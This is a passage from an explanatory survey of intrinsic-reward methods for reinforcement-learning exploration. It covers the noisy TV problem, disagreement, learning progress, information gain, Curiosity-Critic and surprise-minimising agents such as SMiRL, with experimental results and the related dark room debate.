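Their simplest test of noise used images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by another 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error continued to give a higher reward for the 1s, while disagreement fell almost to zero for both. In a copy of the maze, disagreement performed better than prediction error when the television was present and about as well when it was absent.

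This depends on the models having been trained on enough of the noise. *URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that train without a task reward, describes disagreement as immune to the noisy TV problem, provided the agent has thoroughly explored the noisy part. Early in training, the models' predictions differ for noise as they do for everything else. A television with a huge number of images may keep the models at that stage, because each new image is also an unfamiliar starting point for the next prediction.

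Mavor-Parker and colleagues found this weakness in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*. They added an action that replaced the next frame with random photographs, and agents rewarded by either disagreement or Random Network Distillation (RND) kept choosing it. In *Super Mario Bros.*, disagreement did considerably worse with random pixels than with photographs. RND has no trouble with a screen that shows only four pictures, but when the supply is practically endless, the agent can always find a new one.

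### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed estimating the noise and taking it off the reward. Their network predicts both the next observation, μ̂, and a variance σ̂² for each number in it:

r_int = ‖s′ − μ̂‖² − w · (sum of the predicted variances)

If w = 1 and the predicted variances are correct, subtracting them cancels the irreducible error on average and leaves the reducible part. For a sensor with noise of standard deviation 10, the average squared error and the predicted variance are both 100, so the average reward is zero, although a single reading can still produce a large positive or negative reward. The video game experiments used w = 2, so that noise the network had learned to expect gave a negative reward on average and the agent had a reason to avoid it.

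The network learns the variance by minimising, for each number it predicts,

(s′ − μ̂)²/σ̂² + λ ln σ̂²

A large variance makes the squared-error term small, and the logarithm stops the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. With λ = 1, the expression is twice the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian, without the constant term.

The main comparison used small grid worlds of four or six rooms, where one action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. An agent rewarded for squared error visited far fewer states as a result, and RND also did poorly. The agent that subtracted variance and one rewarded for disagreement were almost unaffected. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, only the agent that subtracted variance still explored well, although ICM and RND explored better without the added randomness. Subtracting variance also kept an ICM agent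 out of the trap in *Bank Heist*.

The network fits its variance estimate to its own errors, including errors that further training would remove. It can therefore treat something it has not yet learned as noise and cancel the reward for learning it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the method will separate noise from learnable error, and that variance estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar situations, where a curious agent most needs them.

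The results also depend on λ. In an early version of the grid-world experiment, agents with λ = 0.1 found 100 new states without the television and 92 with it. With λ = 1, the statistically natural value, they found 85 without it and 5 with it. The formula implies that a network free to fit any variance would overestimate it tenfold at λ = 0.1. In these mostly empty grids, though, the network predicted too little noise, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues limited the reward to between 0 and 1 in case the network overestimated the variance.

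### Latent Bayesian surprise

Bayesian surprise is the amount by which an observation changes an agent's beliefs. VIME, a method from 2016, applies it to beliefs about the connections of the world model, which is expensive because the model must update after every step. Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, apply it instead to a short hidden description of the next state, z. One network predicts a distribution for z before the agent sees the result (the prior), and another does so afterwards (the posterior). The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

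r_int = D(q(z | s, a, s′) ‖ p(z | s, a))

They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They added a number to the agent's observation and an action that could set that number to a new random value. When the agent used this action, the car stopped in place in the "frozen" version and kept rolling without power in the "evolving" version. The table gives the share of the original task's 100 regions that each agent reached without task reward, averaged over eight runs.

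| Reward | No noise | Frozen | Evolving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Bayesian surprise | 92% | 82% | 87% |
| VIME | 90% | 69% | 84% |
| Disagreement | 91% | 69% | 77% |
| ICM | 92% | 29% | 17% |
| RND | 67% | 31% | 28% |
| None (random actions) | 15% | 12% | 13% |

The rewards based on changes in belief, or on disagreement as a proxy for them, kept most of their coverage, while ICM lost most of its coverage. But the noise here was a single number, and the formula alone does not guarantee the same result with a richer source. Suppose z records which of four pictures appears on the screen. The prior divides its probability equally among the four, and the posterior puts all of it on the picture that appeared. The divergence is then 2 bits at every press, the same as ordinary surprise.

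The way the model is trained can prevent this. It learns to reconstruct s′ from z while keeping the divergence small, and recording a random detail in z increases the divergence. If that increase outweighs the improvement in reconstruction, the model leaves the detail out, the prior and posterior match, and the reward vanishes. If the improvement is larger, as it might be for a large and striking picture, the agent can keep collecting the reward. Mazzaglia and colleagues interpret their reward as surprise that steers the agent away from random states, assuming that the learned posterior is close to the true one. But in the screen example, the reward would still be 2 bits even if the posterior were exactly right.

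### Curiosity about hidden states

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, use almost the same formula in a model with memory:

r_int = D(q(z_t) ‖ p(z_t))

The prior p comes from the agent's memory and its last action, and the posterior q also uses the current observation. They limit the reward to between 0 and 1. The important difference is that their model uses z_t to predict the next observation, while the model of Mazzaglia and colleagues reconstructs the one it has just received. If a wall takes on a new random colour at every step, its current colour gives no information about the next one, so storing it doesn't improve the model's predictions.

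Tinker and colleagues trained simulated ducks with a small camera to leave a T-shaped maze, using 360 agents of each of six types. The near exit gave a reward of 1. The far exit, behind an obstacle, gave 0 or 10 with equal probability, an average of 5. In half of the experiments, walls near the worse exit changed colour at every step. These walls made agents rewarded for prediction error significantly less likely to choose the better exit, and some went round in circles watching the colours. The changing walls did no measurable harm to agents with hidden-state curiosity, and the same was true in larger mazes with up to three levels of branching.

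These walls changed regardless of what the duck did, so its actions only controlled whether it saw the noise. The noise also lasted only one step. If a random picture stayed on a screen until the next press, storing it would help the model predict what the agent sees while it waits, and each press could again bring a reward. Whether this happened would depend on how heavily training penalises the divergence. Tinker and colleagues found their settings by extensive trial and error, and acknowledge it can be hard to choose this penalty and the weight of the curiosity reward so that the agent ignores useless noise.

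A different repair rewards the fall in prediction error over time, known as learning progress, instead of estimating the noise.

### Are people drawn to randomness too?

Researchers long assumed that people do not have this problem, since hardly anyone watches television static for long. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with a task more like changing channels with a remote control than watching static. Participants moved through a network of 61 pictures by clicking one of three disks under each. Six pictures formed a path to the goals, two were traps that led back to the start, and 50 made up a random region. One disk under the fourth picture of the path led into this region. Inside it, two disks led to another random picture and the third always led back to the path.

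Each participant had to find a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the network was set up so that in practice everyone would reach the same one. This goal was worth 2 francs for some participants and 3 or 4 for others. The analysis included 57 of the 63 people recruited (21, 19 and 17 in the three groups).

During the first search, participants learned to avoid the traps but spent more and more time in the random region. The increase from the first half to the second was between 7 and 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval). In later searches, people spent more time in the random region when the goal they knew was worth less. Those who had found only 2 francs had good reason to keep looking, though no disk in the region led to a goal. Their searches got no shorter from the second round to the fifth. Some people in the 4-franc group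 also kept visiting the region, although they had already found the best prize.

Poor memory doesn't seem to explain this, because 30 of the 57 reproduced the entire path from the traps to the last picture before the goal when asked afterwards to draw the connections.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four learning algorithms to the choices: one rewarded for novelty, one for surprise, one for information gain, and one with no intrinsic reward. They defined novelty as −log p(s′), where p(s′) is how often the person had seen that picture, regardless of what came before it. The novelty algorithm best explained most participants' choices. It predicted over 40% of individual choices in the first search and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

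So people did linger in the random part, but apparently more because it had many rarely seen pictures than because it was unpredictable. A region that showed only two pictures, in random order, would separate the two explanations more clearly. The algorithms with intrinsic rewards had 27 adjustable parameters each, and Modirshanechi and colleagues present the winning one as a summary of behaviour that may not match the mental process. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), which reports an earlier experiment by members of the same group, also favoured novelty over surprise and uncertainty. It cautions that people might reasonably explore differently if asked to draw an accurate map instead of finding a goal.

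Attraction to novelty may also have benefits. In *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated agents in many artificial environments. With few exceptions, information gain was the best reward for discovering every state and learning an accurate model, but novelty was best for spreading visits evenly. Spreading visits evenly is useful in a changing world because something valuable may appear in a place the agent has already explored.

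People can also respond to how much they are learning. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022), Poli, Meyer and colleagues let participants move freely between environments whose sequences of events were noisy but learnable. Participants were more likely to stay where they were making more progress, and both expected progress and novelty influenced where they went next.

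## Can an agent be rewarded for learning instead of for error?

Schmidhuber's second proposal of 1991 was to reward the agent for improvements in its predictions, so that it would stop seeking out errors that never shrink. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes how an extra network in the system learned to predict how much the world model would change. Noise pushed the model's settings back and forth without changing them much in the long run, so the extra network learned to predict little change from it.

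### The fall in error after one update

In the simplest version, the agent makes a prediction, observes the result and trains the world model once on that result. It then checks how much better the updated model would have predicted it:

r_int = (error before the update) − (error after the update)

In the room with the lamp and the screen, the world model learns by counting. Before the first press of the switch, it assigns a probability of 1/2 to the lamp changing, and afterwards 2/3. The surprise falls from 1 bit to 0.58, so the agent receives a reward of 0.42. Each later reward is measured from the level of surprise where the previous one ended, so the total reward from the lamp can never exceed 1 bit.

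Suppose the model counts pictures on the screen in the same way, starting from a probability of 1/4 for each. After the first press it gives 2/5 to the picture that appeared and 1/5 to each of the others. The surprise of that picture falls from 2 bits to 1.32, so the agent earns 0.68, more than it got from the lamp. But the model has become slightly worse, because the four pictures are still equally likely and its average surprise at the next press has risen from 2 bits to 2.07.

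| Press | Lamp: fall in surprise | Screen: fall for the picture just seen | Screen: average fall for a new press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.42 | 0.68 | −0.07 |
| 5th | 0.04 | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| 101st | 0.0001 | 0.04 | −0.0002 |

(The screen columns assume that the four pictures have appeared equally often before the press.)

The middle column is positive because the agent tests the model on the example it has just trained on, which rewards memorising. The rewards shrink here only because a counting model changes less as its data grow. Suppose instead that a model predicts a single number, misses by δ, and always corrects a fixed fraction α of the miss. The error falls from |δ| to (1 − α)|δ|, so the reward is α|δ|, which is the reward for prediction error multiplied by a constant.

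Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) saw the effect of this when they compared 15 intrinsic rewards in *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward*. Their agent chose which of several signals to sample, and a separate predictor tracked each signal. In one test, two signals were noisy, one was constant and one drifted slowly, so the best choice was to sample the drifting signal most often. With the same fixed α for every predictor, most rewards for the amount of learning led the agent to sample the noisy signals. Once each predictor could lower its own α when its errors were only noise, a reward for the size of the change in the predictor's weights worked well. Rewards that required an improvement had a further weakness, because a predictor following a moving target may learn constantly without its error ever falling.

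### Compression progress

Schmidhuber later generalised his proposal from one prediction to the agent's whole history, h, of actions and observations. Let C(p, h) be the number of bits that a compressor p needs to record h. The reward for replacing an old compressor with a new one is

r_int = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Both compressors must work on the same history, since a longer history would need more bits even if the compressor had improved. Better prediction allows better compression because a good code gives short descriptions to probable events. A model that gives the lamp a probability of 1/2 of changing needs 100 bits to record 100 presses. Once the model has found the rule that the lamp always changes, it needs only the few bits that state the rule. A hundred presses of the screen button take 200 bits whatever the model learns. If C includes the length of the compressor itself,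 memorising the pictures doesn't help, because a list of them takes as many bits as it saves.

Schmidhuber's larger example is the law of gravity, a short formula that compresses the record of many falling objects. An agent gets no reward for sitting in the dark, because its history is already as short as it can be, or for watching white noise, because that history can't be compressed.

What counts as noise depends on the compressor. The digits of π look random to a statistical predictor, although a short program can generate them, so an agent with such a predictor would learn to ignore them. The reward is also slow to calculate, because testing two compressors on an entire history can take many time steps. The agent then has to work out which of its past actions led to the reward. Schmidhuber left open how to measure progress accurately without these repeated tests.

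### Progress within one kind of activity

Comparing the agent's recent errors with its earlier ones takes less computation. But if the agent stops pressing the screen button and turns to the familiar lamp, its average surprise drops from 2 bits to almost nothing, and a simple comparison would count this as progress. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) therefore compares errors only within the same kind of activity. It also rejects Schmidhuber's comparison of errors before and after a single example. That comparison is sensitive to random fluctuations, and it fails for a model that memorises each example at once. Such a model has α = 1 in the formula above, so the agent's reward equals the whole error.

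Their method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, has the robot work out for itself which experiences belong together:

1. The robot stores every experience: what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. At first, all of these belong to one region.
2. When a region holds too many experiences, the robot splits it in two. It chooses one sensor or motor setting and a cut-off value, so that the results within each half are as similar as possible.
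3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of errors. The region's progress is the fall in its average error, typically taken over about 25 examples and compared with the same average 15 examples earlier.
4. The robot lists possible actions, finds the region that each belongs to, and takes the one whose region has recently shown the most progress. In a fixed share of steps, typically 35%, it acts at random.

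In a first simulation, a wheeled robot made sounds that affected a toy, and it tried to predict its distance from the toy. One range of pitches made the toy move at random, another made it stop, and a third made it jump to the robot. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump to it, which kept the distance close to zero. When it had little left to learn there, it turned to the sounds that stopped the toy, where the distance depended on the speed of its wheels. It mostly avoided the sounds that made the toy move at random. Over 100 simulations, it learned to predict its distance from the stationary toy about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random.

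The better-known test used a Sony AIBO, a dog-shaped robot, on a baby's play mat. It could turn its head, bite and bash, but not walk, and three sensors detected whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth or faced something that was swinging. In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot first acted at random and then just looked around for a period. Next it bit, and then bashed, in all directions without aiming at a suitable toy. After another period of looking, now mostly around one object, it repeatedly bit the toy it could bite, and finally bashed the toy it could bash.

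Since a run with the real robot took most of a day, Oudeyer and colleagues built a simulation from several thousand recorded actions and ran it 200 times. Only 34% of the runs contained the full sequence, in which looking came first and aimless biting and bashing each came before the aimed version. Every run included a period of regular successful biting, and 78% included one of successful bashing, though nobody had programmed the robot to do either. But the toys came back to rest after each action and the robot considered only its next reward, so the experiment did not test whether progress can lead an agent through several dull steps to something worth learning.

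### Information gain

An agent can also measure learning by the change in its beliefs, without looking at its errors. Suppose it assigns a probability p(θ) to each hypothesis θ about how the world works, and that data D change this to p(θ | D). The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

IG = sum over θ of p(θ | D) · log₂ [p(θ | D) / p(θ)]

If the agent thinks the lamp switch is equally likely to work or be dead, the first press shows which is true and gives log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit of information gain. Further presses give none. If the agent already knows that the screen picks one of four pictures at random, a press gives 2 bits of surprise but no information gain, because no hypothesis has become more or less likely.

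Before acting, the agent doesn't know which result it will see, so it has to average the gain over the possible results. Linke and colleagues show that for a learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, this average is the mutual information between the result and the hypotheses. Schmidhuber and his co-workers used a reward of this kind in 1995. A neural network, however, has far too many possible settings to keep an exact probability for each, and approximations take a lot of computation with large images. Measures of progress based on errors are partly an attempt to get the same effect with less computation.

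### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, designed such a measure for agents that learn from images. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), has a world model that predicts the next image and an error model that predicts how wrong the previous version of the world model would have been. The reward is

r_int = g(o, a) − ε(o′)

Here g(o, a) is the error model's prediction from the current observation and action. The second term, ε(o′), is the logarithm of the current world model's mean squared error on the actual next image. The agent updates both networks every N steps. The world model trains on all stored experience, and the error model trains on a queue of recent errors from the version of the world model the agent is about to replace. The reward is zero until this queue is full.

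The present world model is tested on an image it has not yet trained on, so the agent gets no reward for memorising that image. For pure noise, the two terms settle at the same level and the reward averages zero. Because the errors are measured on a logarithmic scale, the agent gets the same reward for reducing an error from 0.002 to 0.001 as from 0.2 to 0.1, so tiny improvements can continue to be rewarded.

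Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is at least the information gain divided by a positive constant, and that it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent from one step to the next, that a model's likelihood depends only on the logarithm of its mean squared error, and that the new model fits the data at least as well as the agent's updated beliefs do on average. The inequality implies that the agent gained little information when the reward is small, but a large reward doesn't guarantee that it gained much, so the proof doesn't support their description of the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain. The proof also measures the new model's error on the data it learned from, whereas the algorithm measures it on the next image.

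A second theorem is meant to justify predicting the old model's error instead of storing the old model and testing it. A single old model might happen to fit the data better than the new one, which would make the reward negative even though the agent had learned something. This can happen only if the new model is not the best fit.

In the digit test that Pathak and colleagues used to test disagreement, LPM's reward fell to zero for both the predictable and the random digits after about 150 training steps. The method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, which subtracts predicted noise, took about 400 steps and rewarded the two differently until then.

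Hou and colleagues then measured exploration without a task over ten runs in a three-room maze with 2,176 states. LPM covered the most states when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when the agent saw a random photograph each time it stood idle (1,340). Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states covered slightly more states than LPM (1,276 against about 1,269).

Their Mountain Car test, in which one action freezes the car and returns random readings, shows that this robustness can have a drawback. The table gives the share of 100 regions that each agent reached, averaged over five runs.

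| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement | 91% | 61% |
| ICM-style prediction error | 91% | 13% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33% | 13% |

LPM lost the least, but four of its six rivals explored more without noise. With noise, its lead over disagreement is small compared with the variation between its own runs, which had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Hou and colleagues report that LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least twice as many. The intrinsic reward faded as the agent learned the first rooms and rose sharply when it entered a new region.

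### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang point out that an update that improves the latest prediction can make earlier ones worse. They therefore started with a reward equal to the fall in the world model's total error over everything the agent has experienced. Calculating this directly would mean retesting the model on the whole history after every step.

Most of that work cancels out. Take one experience on which the model's error is 0.8 at first, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 after three later updates. The changes earn 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5, which add up to 0.7, simply the first error minus the last. The same holds for every experience. If later rewards count in full (γ = 1), the agent can therefore collect the same total by receiving, at each step,

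r_int = (present error) − (error at the end of training)

The final error is unknown, so a second network, the critic, estimates it from the state and the action. It trains on the world model's error just after each update. Bhaskara and Wang argue that the critic's task is easier than the world model's, because the critic has to learn only how hard a result is to predict, not the result itself.

Both of Schmidhuber's 1991 rewards fit the same formula, but with a cruder estimate of the final error. The table applies all three rewards to the first press of the switch and the first press of the screen button, with error measured as surprise in bits.

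| Estimate of the final error | Resulting reward | Lamp | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Prediction error | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Error after one update | One-step progress | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| True final error | Ideal version of Curiosity-Critic | 1.00 | 0 |

Only the third reward favors the lamp. It is also based on everything the model still has to learn about the lamp, while one-step progress is based on the improvement from a single update.

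Bhaskara and Wang tested the rewards on a 30-by-30 grid of cells. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The agent started on the border and took 35,000 steps. The table gives the world model's final error on the learnable left half, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Final error |
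|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, applied to the pattern | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step progress | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| RND, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that predicts one half for every pixel has an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. The agent rewarded for one-step progress did far better, but it did worse than random moves on average and in four of the five runs. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the high variance of an estimate based on one sample. The arithmetic for the screen suggests that the agent also gets some reward in the noisy half, because an update on a random pattern reduces the error for that pattern. Random movement is also a strong baseline on an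 open grid where the learnable cells are easy to reach.

Curiosity-Critic spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random moves and 95% for a version given the noise level. The gap between 71% and 95% suggests a weakness in the critic. It trains on the model's current error, which matches the final error only when the model has finished learning. Early in training, the model's errors were still large, so the critic's estimates for learnable cells rose too, and a high estimate cancels the reward for visiting the cells the agent should visit.

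A later robotics experiment used a similar baseline with more realistic images. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to collect images for a network that compresses and reconstructs them. The basic reward was for images that the network reconstructed badly. Adding the world model's raw prediction error to this reward cut the final reconstruction error by 6.8%. Rewarding prediction error only where it exceeded a learned reference level instead cut it by 14.5% and made the arm move more smoothly. Raw error had encouraged large, abrupt movements because they are hard to predict.

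### The alarm environment

It is hard to tell from these experiments whether a reward is bad or the agent failed to maximise a good one. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, avoided this problem by deriving which policies maximise each reward, then examining how much an agent finds out by following them.

The main example is a machine with buttons, a display, and an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. If it plays, it isn't told this, but the display keeps responding to button presses with partly random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, and it can hear the alarm in both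 modes.

An agent that inspected can convincingly imitate the other agent's record by copying what it heard from the alarm and generating the display's outputs from the known rule. A playing agent cannot reconstruct the answer that inspection would have given, because however long it has heard nothing, the alarm may still ring later or may never ring. Any method of guessing is wrong at least half the time in at least one of these two cases.

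More generally, policy A dominates policy B if, in every possible world, a long enough record from A can be used to imitate a record from B of any fixed length to any desired accuracy. The imitation may use random numbers but not knowledge of which world is real. If B's records cannot be used to imitate A's in the same way, A strictly dominates B, and an agent that follows B misses evidence it could have had. Here, inspecting strictly dominates playing.

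| Reward | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Visit counts (1/√count for each kind of observation) | Plays, when the score covers 64 steps or more |
| Surprise | Plays, for every discount factor below 1 |
| Empowerment (how much the agent's actions influence what it later observes) | Plays, for every discount factor below 1 |
| Information gain, discounted or over a limited time | Inspects |
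| Information gain, undiscounted and without a time limit | Either, because all policies tie |

The surprise reward fails even with a perfect predictor, because the agent is still rewarded for the display's known randomness. Empowerment rewards the agent for being able to change the digits, whether or not it learns anything from changing them.

The tie in the last row is less obvious. Viteri and colleagues give the agent a prior probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on. After ten silent opportunities, the probability of a later alarm is only about 0.1%, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. On average, the playing agent therefore ends up with the same 2 bits of information as the inspecting one. Yet at every moment there are possible worlds in which the alarm is still to come and the agent has wrongly become more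 confident that it never will. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the designer trusts the prior or wants a guarantee for every world. Discounting breaks the tie in favour of inspection because inspecting provides the information sooner.

Rewards for changes in belief can also go wrong by depending on how the agent reaches its final beliefs, not just on what it has learned. In a second example, one action reveals four unknown bits at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. Suppose the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities. Learning all four bits at once moves the probability of the true world from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen to zero, which earns 1.875. Each bit learned separately earns 1, so the second action earns 3 and the agent prefers it, even though it teaches less. Information gain ranks the actions correctly,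 giving 4 bits for the first and 3 for the second.

Viteri and colleagues prove that total undiscounted information gain always rewards a strict improvement if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each a positive probability. This is because a small average error then guarantees a small error in every world. For example, if the least likely world has probability 0.01, the error in any single world is at most 100 times the average. With infinitely many worlds, the result still holds if each has positive probability, the prior's total uncertainty is finite, and the set of worlds is compact. Compactness roughly means that a sequence of ever more similar worlds always approaches a world in the set. The alarm example fails this condition because machines with later and later alarms approach one that announces an alarm and never rings, and no such machine is among the possibilities.

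The guarantee assumes exact beliefs and perfect maximisation, so it does not apply directly to LPM or Curiosity-Critic, which approximate both. Viteri and colleagues found an environment in which one of the policies that score best on compression progress misses available evidence, though they leave open what happens if the compressor knows the set of possible worlds in advance. They also constructed a score that rewards every strict improvement for any set of worlds, but no general algorithm can compute it. In small planning problems, a simplified version led to better evidence than a standard belief-based reward in 18 of 22 cases, whereas an earlier benchmark had produced no wins.

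## Why would an agent be rewarded for avoiding surprise?

Rewards for error, novelty or learning suit environments where little happens until the agent acts, such as many video games. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) argues that the real world is different because weather, other agents and accidents keep producing new situations. An agent rewarded for novelty could therefore collect its reward by standing still and watching, while keeping things as they are is harder. In the paper's example, a robot outdoors can escape the changing weather by building a shelter. Building it brings unfamiliar sights, but afterwards the robot's observations stay much the same.

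They call such environments unstable. *Tetris* is unstable because pieces keep falling and the board fills up unless the player clears rows. A player who wants the board to look the same in five minutes has to play well.

### Rewarding familiar states

SMiRL, short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, gives the agent more reward the more a new state resembles those it has already seen in the same episode. The agent summarises the past states as a probability density p_θ, where θ stands for the density's parameters, such as averages. Each step runs as follows:

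1. The policy chooses an action from the current state, θ and the number of steps so far.
2. The agent observes the new state, s′, and receives the reward r_int = log p_θ(s′).
3. It refits the density to all the states of the episode, now including s′.

In its basic form, the agent discards the density at the end of the episode and starts again.

The *Tetris* board in the experiments was 4 by 10 squares, and θ recorded how often each square had held a block. The reward is the sum of log θ for every filled square and log(1 − θ) for every empty one. With natural logarithms, a square that has held a block 10% of the time contributes −2.3 when it is full and −0.1 when it is empty.

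The policy needs θ as an input because the reward for a given state changes as the density changes. An agent that observed only the board could not predict these changes in reward for the same position. Observing θ also lets it plan ahead, accepting some unfamiliar states now if they lead to a place where it can stay.

This reward is the negative of surprise, which SMiRL's density measures only by how common a state has been in the episode. Achiam and Sastry's model instead predicted the next state from the current state and the action. SMiRL's density ignores both, so an action with a perfectly predictable result can still earn a low reward if that result has been rare in the episode.

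### What SMiRL learned

After 3,000 rounds of training with no task reward, the *Tetris* agent no longer died and played about as well as one trained on the game's own penalty for dying. Agents rewarded by the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) or Random Network Distillation (RND) got worse over time because they built increasingly varied piles instead of clearing rows. In two *Doom* scenarios, SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while boxes flew at it, whereas novelty-seeking agents jumped off.

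To see where the method should work, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy, or variety, of the states that different agents visited. The table shows how much the entropy for RND and SMiRL agents differed from that for an agent that acts at random. A negative sum of these two differences indicates an unstable environment.

| Environment | RND | SMiRL | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Doom*, "Defend the Line" | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
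| *Tetris* | +1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| *Doom*, "Take Cover" | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| *Gravitar* | +30.8 | −26.5 | +4.3 |
| *Berzerk* | +17.2 | −2.9 | +14.3 |

In *Tetris*, random play already produces about as much variety as RND does, and only SMiRL changes the amount much. In *Berzerk*, random play is instead close to SMiRL, and RND makes the large difference. But the comparison requires a trained SMiRL agent, so it can't show whether variety is hard to reduce in an environment or training failed there. In *River Raid*, for example, SMiRL ended up with more variety than random play.

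In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent could reach a safe room only through doors that changed position in every episode. With SMiRL alone, it did not explore enough to get there. With an added bonus based on visit counts, the agent reached the room, accepting more surprise early in the episode in exchange for much less later.

SMiRL agents could also avoid surprise by losing early. In *Doom* they learned to die as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting state, and in *Tetris* they could end the game quickly by stacking pieces in one tower. Berseth and colleagues therefore made the *Doom* player invulnerable during training and let the *Tetris* episode continue after a lost game, changes that partly explain the agents' skill at surviving.

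SMiRL can also supplement a task reward. It helped the humanoid learn to walk faster and with fewer falls. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) reports that adding SMiRL with a weight of about 0.12 made energy use steadier in a simulation.

### The dark room problem

In the room with the lamp, the screen and the box, nothing happens unless the agent acts. Suppose a SMiRL agent keeps separate statistics for the lamp, the box and the picture, and repeats one behaviour for a long time. Its average reward per step approaches these values:

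| What the agent keeps doing | Reward (bits) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | The room always looks the same |
| Opening the box | −0.92 | The box is open one step in three |
| Pressing the lamp switch | −1 | The lamp is on half the time |
| Pressing the screen button | −2 | Each picture appears a quarter of the time |

Waiting brings the most reward, so the agent has no reason to learn how the box opens. This is the dark room problem, in which an agent rewarded for predictability tends to seek a place where nothing happens. Rewarding accurate predictions of each action's result would help only a little, because using the switch or the box would bring as much reward as waiting only after the agent had learned to predict the results.

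If the room is unstable, the same reward favours learning a sequence of three actions. Suppose the screen changes its picture at every step until the agent opens the box, which switches the screen off for good. Waiting then earns −2 per step. An agent that opens the box may earn less than that for a few steps, but its reward then rises towards zero as the blank screen becomes familiar.

Critics have also raised the dark room problem against the free-energy principle, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It holds that living things perceive, learn and act so as to keep their surprise low. (Free energy is an upper bound on surprise.) Critics ask why, if this is true, animals don't find a dark corner and stay there. Hunger is not a sufficient answer because, as Sun and Firestone (2020) point out in *The Dark Room Problem*, hunger in a dark room is highly predictable.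 Someone lying there could foresee getting hungrier and finally dying, with no prediction error along the way.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the debate over this question as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the agent's model, m. A dark room has low entropy, H(s), but the agent minimizes H(s | m), its average surprise given what it expects. Suppose an animal has evolved to expect darkness 1% of the time and sixteen equally likely daylight scenes the rest of the time. Darkness then has a surprise of 6.6 bits and each daylight scene only 4.0, so the animal leaves the dark room. Cave animals stay because they have evolved to expect darkness.

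This works only if the animal keeps its expectation even when experience contradicts it. If it refitted its model to what it had recently seen, as SMiRL does, it would soon expect darkness.

Thornton, the theorist, objects that the reply relies on the agent's expectations to explain its behaviour. He imagines four camera robots at a football match, all of which minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink patch appears in the image, one crashes into a barrier trying to get a sharper view, one does nothing, one wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and one recognises an elephant and flees. If any behaviour minimises surprise under some set of expectations, the principle is true by definition. Friston answers that evolution selects among the models, and that only one has the lowest average surprise in a given environment. Clark, the philosopher, doubts that this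 accounts for every important feature of a creature, since accidents of history also shape creatures.

Sun and Firestone compare the reply to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky complained that such an explanation would fit any behaviour. Sun and Firestone also ask why a thirsty agent that predicts it will drink should look for water when it could remove the error by changing the prediction.

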